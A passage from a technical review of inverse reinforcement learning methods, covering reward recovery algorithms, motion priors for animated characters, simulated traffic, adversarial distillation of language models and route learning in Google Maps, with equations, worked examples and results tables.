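$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_E,r_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}},r_{\text{new}})-C\epsilon,$$

where $J$ includes the learner's entropy. The two sides are equal if nothing changes. Choosing the reward that maximises the right side can therefore never lower the likelihood, and Chen and colleagues call this the first formal stability guarantee for IRL.

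The guarantee holds, but the exact rule would never change the reward, because the penalty for a change always exceeds the gain. If the reward changes by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere, the difference of returns can rise by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $C$ in the penalty is at least $2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, which makes the penalty larger than this gain. In the two-room flat with rewards of at most 1, the gain is at most $20\epsilon$ and the penalty is about $111{,}000\epsilon$.

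The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with a coefficient that grows when the reward moves more than a target amount and shrinks when it moves less, and it replaces the exact policy with one trained by a few rounds of SAC. These changes leave a sensible way to keep the reward from changing too fast for the policy to keep up, but no proof of steady improvement. The update still raises the reward on expert samples and lowers it on the learner's, so PIRO is non-adversarial mainly in how closely the policy follows the reward.

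Chen and colleagues used a single demonstration for each task except the hand, which had ten:

| Task | Expert | Maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
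| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −251 | 254 |

The gains over maximum likelihood are modest on the ordinary robots and large in the mazes. Other baselines look badly tuned. FILTER, for example, scored 0.3 on HalfCheetah and −376 on Ant. Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as maximum likelihood, compared with 3 to 14 seconds for GAIL. To test transfer, Chen and colleagues learned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, then used it to train a new policy with wind added. The new policy mostly landed well but sometimes failed, and they give no success rate.

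### Recovering a reward in one pass

Every method described so far repeats something, even if it is only a value update followed by a policy update. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with PIRO's, introduces LFIRL, which trains each component once and then freezes it. LFIRL needs continuous actions, demonstrations and a second recorded dataset from a reference policy $\mu$, which represents how the agent would behave with no reward.

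**From action gradients to soft values.** A diffusion policy is a form of cloning that generates actions by removing noise step by step. To do so, it learns the score $\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a|s)$, the direction in which a slightly wrong action should move to become more typical of the expert. For a soft-optimal expert with entropy weight $\beta$,

$$\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a|s)=\nabla_a\log\mu(a|s)+\frac1\beta\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

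The state value disappears because it does not depend on the action. LFIRL trains a network $\hat Q$ to have these gradients. A second loss term trains the network to score each demonstrated action higher than its close neighbours by a fixed margin.

Suppose the expert's steering angle in some state is normally distributed around 2 with variance 0.5, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. The score, which is the derivative of the expert's log-density, is $-2(a-2)$ at angle $a$, so $\hat Q=-(a-2)^2$ plus any constant. The method then finds the state value $V(s)$ by minimising the average of $e^z-z-1$ over reference actions, with $z=(\hat Q-V)/\beta$. The minimum is at $V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{\hat Q/\beta}]$, so the method never has to compute the integral over actions directly.

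**A correction for each state.** The unknown constant can differ from state to state. This is the freedom that Cao and colleagues identified, and data about action preferences cannot remove it. LFIRL trains an offset $b(s)$ to make the implied reward,

$$\hat Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\big(\hat V(s')+b(s')\big),$$

as small as possible on average in squared size, with a further small penalty on $b$ and a value of zero for absorbing states.

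The third column below shows what this rule gives for the two-room flat when we ignore the small penalty and weight all four state-action pairs equally. The last column shows the reward with every state value set to zero, which is the form CSIL uses.

| State and action | True reward | Smallest consistent reward | State values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
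| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Kitchen, move | 1 | −0.02 | −0.55 |

All three rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy while the door is open. The reward in the third column has a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward, and the one in the last column has a correlation of zero, so the correction helps a great deal here. But the correction picks the smallest of the many rewards that fit, which may not be the true one. If the door is locked, an agent in the hall pushes at it 62% of the time under the reward in the third column and 50% of the time under the true reward.

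LFIRL refits the state value $V$ to the corrected $\hat Q$, then trains a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ on the recorded steps. It uses clipping and rescaling for stability.

The next table compares training times, in hours, on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block, and the pen task. The other methods included AIRL, IQ-Learn, ValueDICE and two adversarial methods with diffusion discriminators.

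| Task | Fastest other method | LFIRL | LFIRL with a ready-made diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| Large maze | 3.05 | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 | 1.87 | 1.52 |
| Pushing a block | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Pen | 3.79 | 1.71 | 1.18 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a speed-up of two to three times. With diffusion training included, it ranges from 1.7 times in the large maze to 3.2 times in the small one. IQ-Learn took 7 to 15 hours. However, LFIRL ends with a reward, and anyone who wants a policy trained on that reward has to run reinforcement learning once more. The table has no entry for this extra run, which the joint methods don't need.

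New policies trained on LFIRL's reward reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the small maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. These results were among the best of all the methods tested. LFIRL had 2,000 demonstrations for each maze and performed worse with fewer.

### When the expert is not soft-optimal

LFIRL's first stage assumes that the spread of the expert's actions reveals how much each action is worth. This assumption fails when the expert always takes the same action $a^*$. The diffusion model adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $a^*$, so the score it learns is $-(a-a^*)/\sigma^2$, apart from a slight rescaling. When $a-a^*=0.1$, the score is −10 for $\sigma^2=0.01$ and −2.5 for $\sigma^2=0.04$. The noise setting, not the expert, therefore determines the strength of the inferred preference. A driver who keeps to the exact centre of a wide road would appear to care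 as much about small deviations as one who keeps to the exact centre of a narrow bridge.

The margin term also conflicts with the assumption, because a soft-optimal expert often picks an action slightly worse than its neighbours. In the steering example, an angle of 3 is worse than 2.9, but the margin trains the network to rank 3 higher. The method is sensitive to the size of the margin, which is set by hand. Success in the small maze was 98% with a margin of 1, 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2.

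Chen and colleagues tested the method with experts trained by SAC, whose random actions should be close to soft-optimal. With a uniform reference policy, the returns were 90% of the expert's on a swimming robot, 84% on Walker and 83% on Hopper. With a Gaussian reference, they were 66%, 81% and 94%. The choice of reference therefore matters, but demonstrations alone cannot show which one is right, because an action may be common either because the reference policy favours it or because it brings more reward. Chen and colleagues say that nobody can verify how the recorded experts in the manipulation tasks chose their actions. LFIRL's good results on those tasks suggest that it tolerates some departure from the assumption that experts are soft-optimal, but no experiment directly varied the size of that departure.

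### Are rewards from a single function less accurate?

The usual objection to IQ-Learn and similar methods is that a value function mixes the reward with the dynamics. In the PIRO paper, Chen, Zou and colleagues argue that this makes the reward inaccurate when the dynamics change, so they chose an explicit reward. Garg and colleagues, however, reported a correlation of 0.99 between IQ-Learn's reward and the true one on Hopper.

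The LFIRL experiments provide a broader comparison. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards on the same samples, averaged over five runs.

| Task | LFIRL | Maximum likelihood | AIRL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
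| Kitchen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Pushing a block | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Pen | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

IQ-Learn scores below AIRL on every task, so the Hopper result does not generalise. But ValueDICE, which also has no explicit reward, scores almost as well as AIRL. Two offline methods with explicit rewards, not shown in the table, averaged only 0.47 and 0.54. LFIRL also recovers its reward from a value function, and it has the highest average. Recovering a reward this way therefore does not in itself make the reward inaccurate. How the method determines the unknown value of each state probably matters more. In LFIRL's own tests, removing the offset made the results worse on every task.

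These correlations do not test the objection about changed dynamics, because every sample came from the original environment. Harmless shaping also lowers them, as the flat example shows, and a high correlation does not guarantee a useful reward. In the large maze, LFIRL had a correlation of 0.84 but a success rate of 31%. The case against transferring IQ-Learn's rewards rests on the algebra of the locked door and on Garg and colleagues' own warning. A direct test would freeze the rewards from IQ-Learn, LFIRL and PIRO and train new agents on each after the same change to the environment.

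## Do these methods work on robots, traffic and language models?

In most applications of inverse reinforcement learning, people care mainly about the policy, and the learned reward is a way of training it. For example, an animator wants a character that moves like an actor, and a developer may want a small language model that answers like a large one.

### Robots and animated characters

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, split the reward into two parts. (The name stands for adversarial motion priors.) A hand-written reward specifies the task, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed. A discriminator trained on motion clips supplies the style:

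$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{style}}.$$

The user states the goal, so nobody has to infer it from the clips, and the clips don't have to show the task at all.

Motion clips record poses but not the motor commands behind them, so the discriminator classifies pairs of successive states. It receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet, but nothing about the task. It learns by least squares to output 1 for the clips and −1 for the character, and the style reward is

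$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\big(0,\ 1-\tfrac14(D-1)^2\big).$$

A classifier output of 1 gives a reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. The least-squares loss avoids the sigmoid function, whose gradient vanishes when the classifier is confident. The rest of the training loop is standard. It uses PPO, a gradient penalty, a buffer of the character's older motions, and episodes that start from random poses in the clips.

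In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. With 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running clips from eight people, it achieved 0.90 of the maximum task return. It walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 metres per second and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had labelled the clips by speed. The return was 0.46 with walking clips alone and 0.63 with running clips alone, so a narrow set of clips can limit performance. In another test, every clip showed either walking or punching, and the humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it. On an obstacle course, the return was only 0.27.

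Each policy needed 100 to 300 million training steps, which took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. At the simulation's rate of 30 actions per second, a physical robot would need 39 to 116 days of continuous practice.

Peng and colleagues also dropped the task reward and had the character imitate single clips. They compared the results with those from a hand-designed reward that makes the character follow a clip pose by pose. The figures are average joint-position errors in metres, after aligning the timing of the character's motion with the clip's.

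| Motion | Pose-by-pose reward | Adversarial motion prior |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Cartwheel | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Backflip | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Side flip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Front flip | 0.278 | 0.425 |

The pose-by-pose reward was more accurate on 18 of the 20 motions tested. On the front flip, the adversarial learner just shuffled forwards to avoid falling. The motion prior is useful mainly when there are many clips, because nobody has to choose which clip the character follows at each moment. Even then, the policy tends to imitate only a few of the behaviours in a large dataset. Without the gradient penalty, performance fluctuated widely and the final motions had visible flaws.

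Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every policy. They suggest that a motion prior could be reused, but warn that its negative examples come from a policy for one task. Other adversarial rewards failed to train new agents for the same reason. Later robotics work, such as *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, replaces the discriminator with DRAIL's diffusion model.

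### A teacher that also shows the action

A discriminator scores how expert-like a robot's action was, but doesn't identify which action would have been better. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide both signals with FA-OPD, the method in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*. In on-policy distillation, a student model acts and a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own behaviour. The teacher is usually a strong model that has already been trained. FA-OPD starts with only demonstrations, so it trains the teacher alongside the student.

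The teacher uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns how to move random noise towards the data. Like DRAIL, it computes one error with the label "expert" and another with the label "learner". The reward is AIRL's log-odds, which here simplifies to

$$r(s,a)=\frac{\text{error}_{\text{learner}}(s,a)-\text{error}_{\text{expert}}(s,a)}{0.1}.$$

Errors of 0.9 and 0.2 give a reward of 7. The teacher also generates an expert-like action in each state the student visits, and a second loss term pulls the student's action towards it. This resembles the method of Ross and colleagues, except that a learned model replaces the expert. The student is a small ordinary network, so the robot doesn't have to run the slower flow model after training.

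FA-OPD had the best final performance on five of six simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks. Cloning did equally well on the sixth, where the demonstrations already covered the simple route to the goal. In a task where a robot arm picks up an object, Wan and colleagues made the starting and goal positions 2.25 times as random as in the demonstrations. FA-OPD's success rate barely changed, while the rates for GAIL and AIRL fell to zero.

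They also trained on demonstrations from walkers of different quality:

| Demonstrator's return | Cloning with a diffusion policy | Cloning with a flow policy | FA-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 247 | 218 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 1,579 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 1,747 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,091 | 2,014 | 4,287 |

Wan and colleagues describe this as robustness to poor demonstrations and say that FA-OPD beat the demonstrator in two cases. The table shows only one, by a margin smaller than the variation between runs. In every row but the first, FA-OPD's return is 80% to 106% of the demonstrator's, so it mostly copies each demonstrator's skill. It imitates better than the cloned policies do, but these results don't show that it can correct a bad demonstrator.

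### Simulated drivers

Tests of automated vehicles need simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle under test. Replayed recordings cannot react, and hand-written rules miss much of the variation between drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to learn simulated drivers instead.

Kuefler and colleagues first applied GAIL to highway driving, using NGSIM, a public set of recorded vehicle trajectories. According to the review, GAIL's drivers kept their lane and followed other cars more realistically than cloned drivers did, especially in long simulations, where the cloned drivers' errors built up. Later extensions of GAIL include PS-GAIL, which trains many cars with a shared policy and makes training gradually harder, and RAIL, which adds reward terms. Two groups used AIRL on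 highways, one to recover rewards that describe different driving styles.

Simulating a whole road is much harder than simulating one driver. If each simulated car has a 1% chance per minute of causing an unrealistic crash, a road with 20 cars has an 18% chance of at least one such crash each minute. One car's error can also push neighbouring cars into situations that don't appear in the recordings.

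The cars' policies all learn at the same time, so an action that worked earlier in training may fail later because the neighbouring cars have changed their behaviour. The discriminator's feedback becomes noisy because each car's behaviour depends heavily on the cars around it. *DecompGAIL* addresses this problem. A single central model could control every car, but it takes more computation and does not reflect how separate drivers make decisions.

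Rahmani and colleagues also list mode collapse among the main limitations. A narrow range of behaviour may be acceptable in an animated character, but it makes a traffic test much less useful, because the rare aggressive or hesitant driver may be the one who exposes a fault. They add that a learned reward may not transfer to a different road layout or traffic density. The case for adversarially trained drivers over cloned ones is therefore reasonable for long simulations of familiar roads, but weak for the unusual events that safety tests need most.

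### Text as a decision problem

As in rePIRL, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action appends the next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, so it is behavioural cloning. A language model does not need practice to discover the transitions, because they are certain and already known. The usual argument for practice is that the learner finds out how to recover from mistakes, as a robot does when it steers back on course. This argument is weaker for text because a model normally cannot delete a wrong token.

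Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that its relation to SFT is visible. Their version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi(a|s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary SFT. The second term penalizes the square of the reward implied by the policy and its values, which keeps that reward small and links each token to what follows. The values come from the language model's own output scores. With $\lambda=0$ the method is SFT. The method doesn't need to generate text during training.

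IQ-Learn slightly improved T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters at summarisation and school mathematics, and made their answers more varied. On the smallest summarisation datasets, SFT overfitted and got worse over time, while IQ-Learn did not. GAIL worked on T5 only when it started from an SFT model, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, a newer Google model.

With the largest T5 model, an SFT update took 1.03 seconds and an IQ-Learn update took 1.36 seconds. A GAIL update took 1.41 seconds, plus about 1.82 seconds to generate the text it needed, so it took roughly three times as long as SFT.

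Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward tracked quality, using a version of IQ-Learn that trained partly on the model's own text. The rank correlation between the reward and a standard measure for each task was 0.64 for summarisation, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. The summarisation and translation measures are based on overlap with a reference text, so a reward for text that resembles the demonstrations should correlate fairly well with them. The low correlation for mathematics suggests that the reward contained little information about whether the answer was right.

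### Copying a stronger model from its answers

Companies often sell access to a language model without revealing its token probabilities. A developer who wants to train a smaller model on it has only the text of its answers. *SODA* (2026) describes SFT on those answers as the standard baseline. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead use generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a discriminator $D$ gives each complete answer a score. For a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$ to the same prompt, it minimises

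$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The student's reward is $D(y_S)$. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers per prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the score on held-out prompts from the training source rose from 48.7 to 49.2 with SFT and to 50.8 with GAD. On three other sets of prompts, the average stayed at 48.3 with SFT and rose to 50.0 with GAD. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, above its teacher's 51.7, so this grading scale probably doesn't distinguish well between strong models.

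Another weakness of the comparison is that Ye and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were not too long, which favours a method whose scores fluctuate more. But human judges also preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the cases in almost every comparison, and preferred the alternative in fewer than 30%.

The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit its errors after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The discriminator also needs warm-up training. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly worse than with SFT.

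If the discriminator follows the student too closely, the reward overreacts to temporary changes in the student. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) takes half of the discriminator's training examples from earlier versions of the student. The discriminator's score for an answer serves as the reward. Ideally, this score is the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the teacher to its probability among the student answers used in training. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score is then 2.77 higher for A than for B. If earlier students gave A half the time, mixing in their answers reduces this gap to 2.01.

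The mixture also introduces a bias. Once the student matches the teacher, a fresh discriminator would score A and B equally, but with those old answers still in the mixture, A keeps an advantage of 0.77, which pushes the student past the teacher. The store keeps only recent answers, so this bias fades if the student stabilizes. Ma and colleagues still report gains over GAD of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two students, three automatic judges and four sets of prompts. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once during training with the old answers and six times without them.

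### Learning to reason from answers alone

Reinforcement learning has trained language models to reason on problems where a program can check the answer. Many demonstrations, such as good poems or expert answers on a forum, have no such checker and no record of the expert's thinking. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn from such demonstrations. Maximising the likelihood of an expert's answer would require summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. The paper's method, RARO, instead learns a reward for the answer alone and lets the model find the reasoning.

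The reward comes from a critic, which compares the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded when it is right, and the policy when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both get a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and its feedback would be noise. The same language model serves as both policy and critic, and it reasons in text before it judges.

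The table compares RARO with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. For poetry, the table shows how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the likelihood of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
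| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

The third row is a simpler rival with no critic, which rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. Its weakness on Countdown fits a general problem with such rewards. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from one of them, VeriFree, if it starts with almost no chance of producing the reference answer. Using the log-probability helps in principle, because a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 0.000009 to the probability but 2.3 to its logarithm. But Cai and colleagues also tried a log-probability reward, and it still did poorly on Countdown. They suspect that the untrained model's reasoning was too poor to make its probabilities informative.

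RARO's mathematics results depend partly on the critic seeing the expert's answer alongside the model's. If the two final answers agree, the critic can declare a tie, and if they differ, at least one is wrong, which is some of the information a checker would provide. Poems have no final answer to compare, so the fourfold improvement over SFT on poetry is better evidence that RARO works on tasks without a checker. However, that result relies on one automatic judge, and the model still lost three times out of four.

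RARO's advantage over SFT depended on its stabilising measures. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, RARO scored 41.3% and SFT 35.7%. RARO's score fell to 35.4% without a store of past answers for the critic, and to 35.9% without reasoning by the critic. Unlike a fully trained GAIL discriminator, the critic was still useful after training. Using it to judge a knockout tournament between 16 of the model's answers raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

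### Why should this beat supervised fine-tuning?

Some methods that look adversarial turn out to be SFT in disguise. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own earlier answers. After one round, it matched a model trained on 62,000 new preference comparisons, and after another it was ahead on most benchmarks. But Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that a variant of SPIN with a linear loss has the same expected gradient as SFT. The part that pushes down the model's own answers averages to zero:

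$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

SPIN itself uses a logistic loss. As in ASAF, its first gradient in each round is half the SFT gradient, and only later steps can differ from SFT.

A similar result has been proved for learning from human preferences. A developer can fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs and then run reinforcement learning on it, or fit the policy to the comparisons directly. If the two approaches can represent the same set of rewards and both reach their optimum, they produce the same policy. Neither the reward model nor text sampled from the policy adds information to the data.

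Experiments nevertheless favour learning a reward model first. Swamy and colleagues used two methods to train Pythia models to summarise forum posts, with the same data, starting model and optimiser for both. One was the direct method, DPO, and the other was a version that sampled new summaries and ranked them with a learned reward model. GPT-4o preferred the second method's summaries to a reference 10 to 12 percentage points more often than it preferred DPO's.

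They tested five existing or plausible explanations:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** The labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, so they contain no new human judgements.
- **The direct method strays too far from the starting model.** Both methods had the same penalty for straying, and the gap remained.
- **Extra samples make the search easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped.
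- **Reward models benefit from more varied data.** The gap survived when all the data came from one model.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that judging is often simpler than generating. A simple reward takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, as in the maze with 1,000 possible goals. Direct training searches the much larger set of all policies.

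Three results matched this explanation's predictions. A reward model much smaller than the policy judged summaries about as well as a large one. Writing a two-word summary was hardly harder than judging one, and on that task the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank to about one percentage point. The advantage disappeared when the true reward was the word overlap with a hidden reference summary, because a judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out.

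The last test is less decisive than it looks, because a reward model that cannot learn the true reward would make reinforcement learning useless under any of the explanations. The theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant at every dataset size tested. The researchers take this to mean that summarisation needs far more data than they had.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments used preferences, and the successes with demonstrations may have other causes. IQ-Learn learns a value function, which they argue is as hard to learn as the policy, so their explanation cannot account for its gains. Its resistance to overfitting is a more plausible cause. In distillation, a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, so the choice of divergence matters. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, SFT spread the student's probability over everything the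 teacher did, while GAD concentrated it on behaviour the student could reproduce. RARO has a simpler advantage over SFT because it trains the model to reason before answering, while SFT trains it only to answer. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% as the limit on reasoning grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, while SFT's stayed at 40.7%.

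## When is a full solve in the inner loop still the better choice?

A full solve after every reward update is the better choice when there is already an accurate model of the environment and a planner that solves it quickly. The inner loop then needs no trials, and a full solve avoids the errors that a half-trained policy introduces. If each solve takes millions of trials, repeating it after every reward update is wasteful.

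| | Nested loop | Adversarial | Adversary-free | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires known dynamics | Yes, for an exact solve | No | No | No |
| Trials in the environment | None with a model; otherwise a training run per reward update | About one training run, less with a replay buffer | From none to about one training run | None |
| Computation | One planning problem per reward update | One training run plus a discriminator | From a few supervised fits to one training run | One supervised fit |
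| Stability | High with an exact solve and a linear reward | Depends heavily on the regulariser and reward formula | Often better than adversarial, but value estimates can explode | High |
| Reusable reward | Yes, as far as behaviour reveals it | Sometimes, if the reward depends only on the state | Sometimes; IQ-Learn's depends on the dynamics | No |
| Expresses uncertainty about the reward | Only in Bayesian versions | No | Only in Bayesian versions | No |

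### What an exact solve provides

When the dynamics are known and the number of states is manageable, dynamic programming can compute the soft-optimal policy and how often it visits each state. The learner average in the gradient then has no sampling error and no bias from unfinished training. Zeng and colleagues designed their single-loop method for large problems, but they agree that the nested loop is manageable in small ones.

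If the reward is also linear in known features, the convexity that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for the min-max loss rules out poor local solutions. In the two-room flat, the expert who switches rooms at every step has a discounted kitchen total of 4.74. If the reward is $\theta$ per kitchen step, the soft-optimal policy's total is $9\,\sigma(0.9\,\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This total rises steadily with $\theta$ and equals 4.74 only at $\theta\approx0.117$. With a sensible step size, gradient steps converge to this value from any starting point, whereas an adversarial run can circle it.

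Exact solves also make failures easier to diagnose. If the fitted policy still behaves unlike the expert, the cause must be the features, the dynamics model or the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. In an adversarial run, it could also be the discriminator, the policy optimiser or the balance between their learning rates. With a neural-network reward, the objective is no longer convex, but the gradient is still exact.

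### A planner for the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) showed in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that a planner inside the loop can work at a very large scale. They learned route preferences from 110 million recorded trips on a network with 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one. A given turn always leads to the same segment, so the map can serve as the transition model.

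A reward suits route planning better than a policy because the best turn depends on the destination. A policy stored as a table of turn probabilities would need separate entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations, while one table of rewards works for all of them. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google computes the rewards once, stores them and answers each request with a fast graph search.

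Maximum-entropy IRL normally passes values outwards from the destination, one turn at a time, until they reach the whole network. Receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP) shortens this step:

```
for each recorded trip
    V(s) ← reward of the best route from s to the destination, for every segment s
    repeat H times
        Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + V(s')
        V(s) ← log Σ exp Q(s,a)
    model driver: choose H turns with probability proportional to exp(Q),
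        then follow the best route
    at each point of the trip
        raise the reward along routes that begin with the traveller's actual turn
        lower the reward along routes that begin with the model driver's turn
```

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the best routes with little computation. The horizon $H$ sets how many turns are handled by considering every route, which takes more computation. With $H=0$, the model driver always takes the best route, as in an earlier method, maximum margin planning. An infinite $H$ gives maximum-entropy IRL.

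The horizon also changes the predictions. Suppose a left turn leads to one route with a total reward of −10, and a right turn leads to a second junction with two routes of −10.5 each. With $H=1$, the model compares only the best route after each turn and gives the left turn a probability of 62%. With $H=2$, it counts both routes on the right, and that probability falls to 45%.

In tests, a shortened solve with $H=10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The planner still accounted for the whole trip. Barnes and colleagues suspect that people plan similarly, considering many options nearby and only a rough route beyond.

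An infinite horizon can also make the loss infinite. Suppose every segment offers two ways to keep driving, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra segment doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by 0.61, so the combined weight grows without limit as routes get longer. With rewards of −1, the factor is 0.37 and the combined weight stays finite. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled these jumps with careful initialisation and learning rates. RHIP with a finite horizon does not have this problem.

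To fit the network into memory, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged segments that had only one exit and split junctions that had unusually many exits. These two changes to the graph made training 2.7 times faster and barely affected accuracy. The full reward had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments for single connections between segments. Training the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

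The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched the traveller's route in nine test areas. "Full reward" means a small neural network plus the individual adjustments.

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, full reward | 46.8% | 52.2% |
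| Maximum-entropy IRL, full reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, full reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

RHIP raised the match rate for cars worldwide from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. That is a large improvement on a strict measure, since the average car trip had about 100 segments. Barnes also reports a global gain of 24% for two-wheelers, but the paper had no worldwide data for them, so that figure must come from a smaller area.

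Most of the gain over simpler IRL came from the larger reward model. For cars, switching from the linear reward to the full one added 4.9 percentage points to maximum-entropy IRL, and then using RHIP instead of maximum-entropy IRL added only 0.2. RHIP's lead over the next-best method had a p-value of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, so it could be due to chance.

Some of the individual adjustments corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, and the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The learned reward cancelled the penalty because drivers regularly used the road.

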